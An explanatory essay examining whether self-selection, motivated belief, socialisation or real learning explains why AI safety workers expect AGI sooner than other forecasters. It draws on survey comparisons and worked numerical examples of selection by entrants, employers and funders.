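# Self-selection and motivated belief as explanations of short AI timelines in the safety field

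## The difference in forecasts that needs explaining

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically useful cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Forecasts of its arrival run from the next few years to the next century. A person's forecast is called a timeline, and is usually given as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. A short timeline is one with an early year.

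The safety field consists of the people paid to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and their funders. Some look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend; others test new models for dangerous abilities or work on policy. Timelines shape much of what they do. A fifteen-year programme to train new researchers makes sense if AGI is thirty years away, but makes very little sense if it is seven.

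As a group, people in the AI safety field expect AGI sooner than other informed people do. Working in the field, or being paid to, may have biased their judgement. A more mundane possibility is that the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon, and that their forecasts have hardly changed since. It helps to know how large the difference is before weighing these explanations, but that is harder to establish than it looks from the headline numbers.

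### Safety leaders and a wider panel

The most direct recent figures for the safety field come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment). In February 2026, before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of these respondents, 22% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035. Forty-eight of them also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

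The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automatable once it is possible to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no one adopts them. This definition includes much manual work, and several respondents said it made their forecast dates later. One estimated that it added one to three years compared with a question about computer jobs alone.

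The organisers called the respondents a self-selected group and warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. They gave this warning about the respondents' estimates of existential risk, not their timelines. It applies to the timelines to some extent, since respondents with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Critics also objected to the choice of invitees. Even without those problems, 59 volunteers from one event are a small sample of the field.

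The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, covers a wider group. Its experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. A separate group consists of "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the label through accurate forecasts on a public site for geopolitical questions. They qualified by forecasting world events accurately and did not need to have worked on AI.

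The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the LEAP panel's answers to a question on AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert's year is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047, which are 17 and 14 years later than the Summit's 2033. The experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065. The latest year that anyone at the Summit named was 2045, so all 59 respondents expected AGI before the median member of either LEAP group did.

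Those LEAP dates also make AGI look a little closer than the panelists expect, because they are conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median of 80% in both groups, and then said when it would arrive if it did. The unconditional median is the year by which the overall probability reaches 50%, which is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). For the experts, that is about 2057, halfway between the 50% mark at 2050 and the 75% mark at 2065. The figure is rough, since it multiplies one median by another and interpolates linearly between two points. But it suggests that subtracting 2033 from 2050 understates the disagreement by several years on this count.

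### How far the wording moves the answer

Some other differences between the two surveys widen the gap between their forecasts and others narrow it, but nobody has measured the size of each effect. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its milestone easier to reach and its dates earlier. It also allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, whereas the Summit's machines had to be cheaper than people. Correcting for either difference would widen the gap.

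In other respects LEAP's definition was stricter. Its AGI must be commercially available and, in every primarily non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The Summit's definition could be met even if AI could not do nearly a tenth of all roles. LEAP also asked panelists to forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

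Details like these can matter a good deal, to judge by an older and much larger survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The forecasts are now three years old and serve here as history, but the survey included, in effect, an experiment on wording. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close.

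Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The people who forecast occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. Those who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

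The Summit's definition is worded almost exactly like the version about occupations, except that it asks for 90% of roles, while Grace and colleagues asked for all of them. Safety leaders' forecast is 83 years earlier than that of AI researchers in general when compared with the occupations question, which has the closest wording, and 14 years earlier when compared with the question about tasks. Neither number is very reliable, because the last tenth of occupations may account for a large part of the 83 years, and AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

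Grace and colleagues also varied the format, asking half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. On the question about tasks, people who named years put the 50% date 17 years ahead, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years ahead. That difference arose within one profession from format alone, and it is as large as the gap between the Summit and LEAP's experts. Format probably does not explain that gap, since the Summit and LEAP both asked for years, but its effect here suggests how much these forecasts can change with the way a question is asked.

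The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. The safety leaders' forecasts are earlier in every pairing, and the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definitions that shift a forecast by one or two years. Anyone who needs a single figure could say "more than a decade", though that may be wrong.

Professional closeness to AI also does not by itself produce the shortest timelines, at least in LEAP's panel. Its superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts. They also gave earlier dates on a narrower question, worded identically for all groups, about when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

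### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Surveys that ask insiders and outsiders the same question avoid much of the trouble with wording. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran one in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of its responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

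PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the two samples. The company polled 1,334 employees from all departments, and a polling firm questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. The adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did on any given question. Sacher and colleagues dropped those answers, so the 39% is a share of the adults who had an opinion; as a share of all the adults, it would be about 31% to 34%. The employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% had risen to 44%. None of this comes close to closing the gap of about fifty percentage points.

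Both groups judged when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making the Nobel-level discovery. They broadly agreed on what AI could already do, PyTorchKR notes, but disagreed about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the disagreement seems to be mostly about how fast AI will improve from a starting point that both groups describe in similar terms.

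Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience of AI, and this explanation has some merit. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said they finished tasks suited to it in a quarter of the time or less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were logging six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Most Americans have not seen that happen. But if the staff knew more about what current systems can do, one would expect the two groups to disagree about current systems, and the list of eight tasks did not show this. Any extra evidence the staff have must therefore concern the pace of change, or details too fine for that list to pick up.

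These employees also differ from outsiders in more than experience. They applied to an AI company, the company chose them, they work among people who did the same, and their employer does better when AI does. They are also an imperfect proxy for the safety field. Anthropic grew out of the safety movement, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company that is losing some of the allies who helped to make it, and the poll covered every department. The poll was about a Nobel-level discovery, which is not the same as AGI. It is evidence that insiders and outsiders can give very different answers to the same question, but it does not establish why.

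### Four candidate explanations

There are four main candidates for the cause, and they can operate together.

- **Selection:** people who already expected AGI soon chose to enter the field, or employers and funders chose them, and nobody's forecast had to change.
- **Motivated belief:** forecasts moved after entry because a short timeline is pleasant, useful or profitable for someone whose career rests on AGI being near.
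- **Socialisation:** newcomers drifted towards the views of the people around them, through conformity or through hearing one side's arguments many times over.
- **Learning on the job:** forecasts moved because the work supplied real evidence that outsiders lack.

A government official deciding whether to plan for AGI in 2033 or in 2050 would want to know how far to trust the safety field. If its members learned their short timelines from evidence, the official should move well towards 2033. If the timelines are motivated, the official should discount them, especially where the most money or status is at stake. If the timelines spread through socialisation, the agreement of 59 people may be worth little more than the opinion of the few from whom the rest picked it up. Selection is harder to handle, because every member may have reasoned carefully and honestly, before earning anything from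 the subject, and the early median could still mainly reflect who joined. The official would then have to examine the arguments themselves and consult people who heard them but stayed out of the field.

The official cannot tell from a single survey which of these situations is real, because each of the four processes would produce an early median.

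## How self-selection alone can fill a field with short timelines

Self-selection on timelines happens when, among people who could do safety work, those who expect AGI sooner are more likely to take it up. Only the timelines people held before entering the field count. According to Heckman (1990), *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, selection bias arises when a sample is drawn by any rule other than simple random sampling from the population of interest. Here that population is everyone competent to judge when AGI might arrive, and the sampling rule is many separate career decisions.

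Economists have long studied the same problem with earnings. *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* begins with a 1951 paper by Roy about workers who choose between fishing and hunting. The workers choose the job they expect to do well at, so comparing fishermen's incomes with hunters' does not show how fishing would affect any particular worker's income. Similarly, comparing safety researchers' timelines with other people's does not show how safety work affects a researcher's timeline.

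Strictly, self-selection requires that people enter the field partly because they expect AGI soon. The arithmetic below would be the same if some other trait, such as a taste for futuristic technology, led people both to expect AGI soon and to want a job in AI. Employers and funders select people too, but the field could fill with people who have short timelines even if they accepted every applicant.

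### What a person weighs before entering

Someone who is thinking of working on AI safety has to judge four quantities, which fit into a simple formula:

value of entering = *p* × *s* × *h* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within the person's working life, and *s* is how much the world stands to lose if it does. *h* is the fraction of that loss the person could expect to prevent, and *c* is what they give up, including salary, years of training and the good they might have done in another job. They enter if the result is above zero.

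Few people do this calculation explicitly, but career advice in the field covers the same considerations. *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, opens with the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030. It then turns to the risks, the small number of people working on them (a few thousand full time) and the reader's own skills and alternatives. A reader who rejects the opening claim has much less reason to act on the rest.

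An earlier date raises *p*, but even a forty-year difference in dates can change it by only a little more than a factor of two. Two 26-year-olds in 2026 might both plan to work until 2065, with one putting the 50% point for AGI at 2035 and the other at 2075. If each thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year that it has not arrived already, the first gives it a 95% chance of coming before retirement, and the second gives it 42%.

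The date also affects the other terms. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers how much good a person can do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The risk that AI systems seize control from humans is probably higher in the early case, because institutions have less time to prepare and AI will probably improve faster once it does its own research. Fewer people will be working on the problem by then, so each may count for more. These considerations raise *s* and *h*.

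But Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very short timelines carry a greater risk that a few people end up with most of the power. A person therefore does more good in the 2027 case only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition.

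An early date can also make *c* much smaller. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left for fear that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. Giving up a degree is not much of a sacrifice for someone who doubts they will live to use it. The same applies to a pension. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established safety organisation, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Soares was already in the field, so this is not evidence about who enters it, but anyone outside it with the same forecast would find a job without a pension easier to accept.

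### When an early date keeps people out

Short timelines can also keep people out of the field, most obviously those who think they would arrive too late. *How do I plan my life* is by an undergraduate who wants to help with AI safety but could not finish a doctorate before 2031, and who cites forecasts that put AGI at around 2030 or earlier. In the formula, this student's *p* is high but *h* is close to zero. Femi (2025), however, suggested in *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* that an extra researcher might become much more valuable during the transition to a mostly autonomous economy, but did not feel able to argue the point either way.

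There are decent replies to the worry about being too late. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. It recommends that people with some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. An early date can also change how people enter the field without keeping them out. *Timelines to what* weights each period by how much a person's decisions would matter in it, and puts 44% of the weight before 2029. On those numbers, a master's degree is no longer worth doing, because the student would miss the most important years. Someone persuaded by this would enter sooner and with less training.

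Self-selection also depends on the kind of work. Outreach to school and university students takes a long time to produce results, as does support for politicians in junior offices, and Forethought rates both as more valuable if AGI is further away. Funders also benefit from somewhat longer timelines, since it takes years to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. If self-selection explains the field's short timelines, it should be strongest among people who work directly on preventing an AI takeover, and weak or even reversed among those whose work takes decades to produce results.

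Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022 fit the general pattern. Gates concluded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that believing AGI would happen at all was nearly a prerequisite for worrying about its risks. Researchers with earlier timelines were also more interested in working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The three who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years.

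This is weak evidence for selection, because Gates often skipped the question about alignment work with people who thought AGI would never come, and because expressing interest is a much smaller step than changing jobs. When Gates wrote to the researchers five or six months later, 15% of those who replied said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

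### Ten thousand people and 140 entrants

An example with invented figures shows how much self-selection could skew the field toward short timelines. Suppose that 10,000 people have suitable training for safety work. Of these, 20% expect AGI by 2035, 30% expect it between 2035 and 2050, and 50% expect it later. The three groups enter the field at rates of 5%, 1% and 0.2%, respectively.

| Expects AGI | People | Entry rate | Entrants | Share of the field |
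|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 71% |
| 2035 to 2050 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 21% |
| After 2050 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 7% |
| All | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 | 100% |

The median person in the pool expects AGI in 2050, and the median entrant expects it before 2035. The field's median is earlier because most people who expected AGI later chose other work, not because anyone changed their mind.

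The people who stayed out have almost the same timelines as the original pool. Of the 9,860 outsiders, 1,900 (19%) expect AGI by 2035, compared with 20% of the pool before anyone entered the field. That leaves 95% of the people with short timelines outside the field, where they are a minority that is easy to overlook in a survey.

The 71% is close to the 73% of Summit respondents with timelines that short, but the numbers behind the 71% are invented, so the match is a coincidence and not evidence of self-selection. The field could also reach 71% with no selection. If everyone entered at the average rate of 1.4%, the field would start with 28 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 112 who do not, and 72 of those 112 would then have to change their minds.

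People who think it is too late also make little difference, unless there are very many of them. If a quarter of the 2,000 people with short timelines think so and none of them enters the field, 75 of its 115 members, or 65%, still expect AGI by 2035.

### How strong the selection has to be

In the example, each step to an earlier group multiplies the entry rate by five. The next table keeps the same pool and varies that multiplier. Medians between 2035 and 2050 are calculated by assuming that the dates in that range are evenly spread.

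| Multiplier per step | Entry rates, earliest group to latest | Share of the field expecting AGI by 2035 | Median of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 1% | 20% | 2050 |
| 1.5 | 1.5%, 1%, 0.67% | 32% | about 2043 |
| 2 | 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 42% | about 2039 |
| 2.5 | 2.5%, 1%, 0.4% | 50% | 2035 |
| 5 | 5%, 1%, 0.2% | 71% | before 2035 |
| 10 | 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 85% | before 2035 |

A multiplier of 2.5 moves the median by 15 years, close to the 17-year gap between the Summit's respondents and LEAP's experts. At that multiplier, people who expect AGI by 2035 enter the field about six times as often as people who expect it after 2050. A multiplier of 1.5 moves the median by about seven years, so something else would have to explain the other ten or so.

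Only the ratios between the entry rates matter. If every rate fell by half, the field would be half the size, with the same mix of beliefs. In the pool, the odds that a person expects AGI by 2035 are 1 to 4. In the original example, people who expect this enter the field at 5%, ten times the average rate of 0.5% for everyone else, so the odds within the field are 10 to 4, or 71%.

Selection can only concentrate a belief that some people in the pool already hold, so it must be much stronger to produce a majority when the belief is rare. If only 5% of the pool expected AGI by 2035, the same calculation would start with odds of 1 to 19, and a tenfold difference in entry rates would bring the share in the field to 34%. Reaching 71% would take a difference of almost fiftyfold.

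Self-selection can happen at more than one stage of a career. Most people who end up in AI safety first chose a technical subject or a policy career, then chose AI. If people with short timelines are twice as likely as others to go into AI, and then 2.5 times as likely to move from AI into safety, they are five times as likely to end up in safety by this route.

Entering the field is a rare choice, and small changes in incentive can alter the rate of a rare choice by a large factor. This is how the earliest and latest groups in the original example can differ 25-fold in their entry rates, even though forty years' difference in the date only doubles *p*. Suppose that the sacrifice required to enter varies between people along a bell curve. If 0.2% of a group enter, they are the people whose sacrifice is at least 2.9 standard deviations below the average. If 5% enter, the cut-off is 1.6 standard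 deviations below. The 25-fold difference therefore requires the benefit of entering to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations of sacrifice. If half of the late group had entered to begin with, the same increase in benefit would have less than doubled their rate, from 50% to 89%. Real sacrifices may not follow a bell curve, and if very small ones were more common than the curve implies, the effect would be weaker.

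Self-selection can fill the field with short timelines even if nobody in it reasoned badly or wished for AGI to be near. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that when rational people start from different beliefs and choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed, they tend to choose options whose chances they have overestimated, because people who underestimated an option's chances mostly chose another one. Safety workers also consider how important the work is, but the same logic applies. People who expect AGI too early are more likely to find the work urgent than people who expect it too late.

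### Katja Grace's argument in 2015

The argument that selection shortens experts' timelines goes back at least to 2015, when Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI authors, applied it to people trying to build AGI. AGI research was then a small subfield, and most AI researchers worked on narrower problems. Grace (2015) compared the two groups in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, written for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI.

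The data came from a collection of public predictions about human-level AI that MIRI had commissioned. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the project's staff removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not really about general AI. They also added a few predictions they knew of. These changes reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65.

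People phrased their predictions differently, so the project converted each one, where it could, into the first year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist. This measure is crude because someone who expected AI by 2020, but was asked about 2060 and said yes, would be recorded as predicting 2060. A colleague of Grace's then sorted the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, mostly from personal knowledge and some web searches.

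Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives medians of 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

The groups were tiny. The 85% amounts to 11 of 13 AGI researchers, and the other groups comprised 16 AI researchers, six futurists and six others. The predictions were also made over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made theirs earlier. People who volunteer a prediction in public may also be unusual. Surveys of similar people gave dates about a decade later on average, though not for every group. The gap between AGI researchers and AI researchers was even wider in Kruel's interviews, with medians of 2031 and 2062, but the collection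 already included those interviews, so they are not a separate confirmation.

Grace offered three explanations for the 18 years: selection, expertise and the planning fallacy (the common habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take). Grace found it hard to imagine that selection had played no part.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes the mechanism. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. More optimistic people are more likely to enter AI, and those most hopeful about human-level AI are more likely to go on to work on AGI. Experts would then be more optimistic than randomly chosen people who knew as much about AI.

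The project estimated that the bias was at most about as large as the gaps between the groups, which were roughly two decades between AGI and AI researchers and several more between AI researchers and others. Some of each gap might come from optimists leaving the other group. But that group is much larger, so losing a few optimists hardly changes it, just as the outsiders in the example above only went from 20% to 19%. The bound also assumes that nothing else was hiding part of the effect. AI Impacts conceded that expertise or wishful thinking could account for some or all of the gap.

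### The test of the curves

Grace then looked for a way to tell the explanations apart. Each group's predictions form a curve showing, for every future year, what share of its members think human-level AI will probably have arrived by then. The planning fallacy might shrink everyone's waiting time by the same proportion, which would squeeze the whole AI curve to the left. Selection would make the AGI curve look like the bottom of the AI curve, or like the AI curve with extra weight on its early part. Expertise might lead well-informed people to avoid certain dates entirely, or make their predictions fall within a narrower range.

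Unfortunately, these curves would all look similar, and all of them roughly fitted the data. For example, counting from 2015, the median AI researcher expected to wait 36 years and the median AGI researcher 18. A planning fallacy that halved every wait would produce this difference. But suppose instead that AGI researchers came from a pool like the AI researchers, half of whom named dates before 2051. If that half moved into AGI research at 5.5 times the rate of the other half, it would supply 11 of the 13 AGI researchers, matching the observed 85% who named dates before 2051.

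The rest of the curve doesn't show why the groups differ either. According to AI Impacts, the gap between them grew from about five years among their most optimistic members to at least sixty among their least optimistic. Halving every wait in one group would widen the gap in this way, but so could selection against people with very late dates, or expertise that persuades people to abandon such dates.

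The sample of 13 people was too small to show fine differences in the curve's shape, since each person accounts for almost eight percentage points. A larger sample would not have fixed the test, because selection can produce almost any curve. If the share of people who name 2030 is three times as large in the field as in the pool, people who name 2030 may have entered at three times the average rate, and the same explanation works for every other year. The two curves can rule out pure selection only if the field contains dates that nobody in the pool held. Otherwise, one needs the entry rates, which cannot be calculated from the two curves alone.

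### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of the problems with volunteered predictions by asking several groups the same question. In 2012 and 2013, they asked respondents to give the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford and of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

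| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI attendees again gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance, but by eight to ten years, about half the gap in the MIRI collection. The groups hardly differed on the date for a 10% chance. The mean year for a 50% chance was also nearly the same, 2073 among the AGI attendees and 2072 among the most cited authors. The median is the better guide here, because respondents could name any year up to 5000 and a few extreme answers can dominate a mean. Still, the difference was not large enough to appear on both measures.

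Some features of the survey may have narrowed the gap. A few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each. Response rates also differed. The AGI attendees knew the organisers, and 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. If AI researchers who thought the subject silly ignored the invitation, the dates for their groups were too early.

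At least one person, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused on those grounds. Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out what others like him believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. They left out the AGI attendees because they considered them biased in the opposite direction.

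Three of the 28 non-respondents answered the follow-up. The two most-cited authors among them gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one philosophy conference attendee gave a much later date than the median for that group. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected AI later, but cautioned that the sample was too small for confidence. It was too small to support any conclusion, since 25 of the 28 still had not replied, and those 25 probably included the people who most despised the question.

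All of these forecasts predate modern language models, and the pool's timelines have shortened since. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that AI researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Selection amplifies this kind of change. Suppose that in the 10,000-person example the share expecting AGI by 2035 doubled to 40%, with 30% in each of the later groups, and that the entry rates stayed at 5%, 1% and 0.2%. There would be 236 entrants instead of 140, and 85% of them would expect AGI by 2035.

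## Selection by employers, funders and survey organisers, and by people leaving

People decide whether to apply for safety work, but employers decide whom to hire, funders whom to pay and survey organisers whom to ask. These decisions count as screening when they depend partly on people's beliefs or on traits associated with them. An employer can screen for short timelines without meaning to, for instance by preferring applicants who find the work urgent.

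Screening multiplies the effect of self-selection. If each of four stages favoured people with short timelines by a factor of 1.6, together they would produce the roughly sixfold difference in entry rates that moved the invented field's median by 15 years. Someone who examined the stages one at a time might see nothing unusual in any of them.

### Career advice and courses

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it used to spend much of its effort on other problems. It narrowed its work in March 2025 because, according to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that people could still influence how it went before governments settled the rules. They planned to write almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI, and to do little or no research into other careers. The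 job board would still list other jobs, but would be more selective about them. One-to-one advice changed less, because the advisers already prioritised people interested in AI risk.

Readers of 80,000 Hours don't have to state a timeline, but those who expect AGI in 2070 now find less advice that fits them. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people would disagree with the change because their timelines differed. The advice can also persuade readers to expect AGI sooner. Someone who reads it at 22, comes to expect AGI by 2032 and takes a safety job at 24 will look self-selected in any study that begins when people take the job.

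The staff also wrote that 2030 was much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Some of them may have joined since then, but if any had already joined, selection cannot explain why they changed their minds.

Courses and fellowships often come next. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, offers a free 30-hour course on AGI strategy. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers treat the course as a strong signal of motivation, though BlueDot has an obvious interest in saying so. Such a course can select for short timelines even if it admits everyone, since people who think AGI is half a century away have little reason to spend 30 hours on it. A fellowship that prefers applicants who have taken such a course inherits that selection, even if its application form has no question about AGI.

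### Hiring

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has published an unusually explicit hiring criterion. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) put "mission alignment" first among the qualities they especially wanted, meaning that team members accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Because this is hard to judge from a CV, they told applicants with no obvious record of work on extreme risks to explain why they wanted to move into that work. They added that the team disagrees a good deal about the details and the best plan.

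Believing that AGI "might come soon" is an easy criterion to meet. LEAP's median expert, who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, could perhaps sincerely agree. The criterion would exclude someone who was sure AGI was a century away, but it does not obviously favour a person with a median forecast of 2030 over one with a median of 2045.

A published criterion also affects who applies, so it produces self-selection as well as screening. Similarly, Farquhar and Shah described their team's research mainly to select candidates who were enthusiastic about its approach, which concentrates on AI systems much more capable than today's.

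Other employers seem to infer applicants' beliefs more than they ask about them. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact wanted people who cared deeply about AI risk and, ideally, had already made career choices that reflected it. Their organisations have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries at large technology companies, so they need people who want more than money. Much of what they looked for had nothing to do with beliefs about AGI. For example, they wanted an engineering lead to have shipped good code and managed other engineers. Forethought tells prospective staff that it takes unusual ideas seriously, such as an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make AI better.

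Screening for concern about risk selects for short timelines only to the extent that the two are correlated. The correlation among the Summit's respondents was weak, but it is probably stronger among applicants, because everyone at the Summit had already been selected for concern at several stages. In a group with few unconcerned people, the correlation can be weak even if it is strong in the wider population.

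### Grants

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a very large funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The head of this grantmaking gave shorter timelines as one reason for the urgency. Many experts had shortened their timelines, and so had the head, largely in response to rapid progress in AI, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of the tools.

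One of Coefficient Giving's teams looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrives soon. The staff profile *Claire Zabel* names the team as AI Short Timelines Special Projects. The other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates, and the head thought most of the work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

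A team like Zabel's selects projects by timeline, which is a little different from selecting people. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 could run an excellent project for that scenario, but is less likely to think of the project, or to leave another job for it, than someone who expects AI to arrive by then.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years. Familiarity with the outlook behind the funder's grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, but the staff expected many strong applicants to hold significantly different views. The listed criteria included a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, a good track record and sound judgement under uncertainty, but did not include a view on when AGI would arrive. Favouring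 familiarity may still favour people who agree with the outlook, since they are more likely to have read up on it.

Other funders also start from an urgent premise. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* says that some steps towards such concentration could plausibly happen within five years and be hard to reverse. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Applicants can take the money without accepting the premise, but anyone who does accept it will be harder to persuade to fund work that won't be useful until 2050.

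Some selection criteria concern only the topic. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found safety organisations, seeks founders who will engage seriously with the risks of transformative AI. To keep the number manageable, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions with no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI.

Funders can also be in a hurry for reasons unrelated to when AGI will arrive. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund is in a hurry partly because it expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive before there are enough organisations to spend it. Anyone can apply, and the fund's stated principles cover early-stage projects, openness and quick replies, but not applicants' beliefs.

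### Donors

Donors who expect AGI soon have more reason to fund safety work now, and they may then prefer grantees who share that view, so selection can occur among both donors and grantees.

In a conversation with Nathan Labenz, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn described how he became a funder. He had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became MIRI, on the possibility that an AI system could improve itself until nobody could turn it off. Tallinn checked the argument for mistakes, found none, and then supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over about a decade. He therefore held the belief before he began giving, but it was more about danger than about dates, and in 2018 he still described the deadline as unknown.

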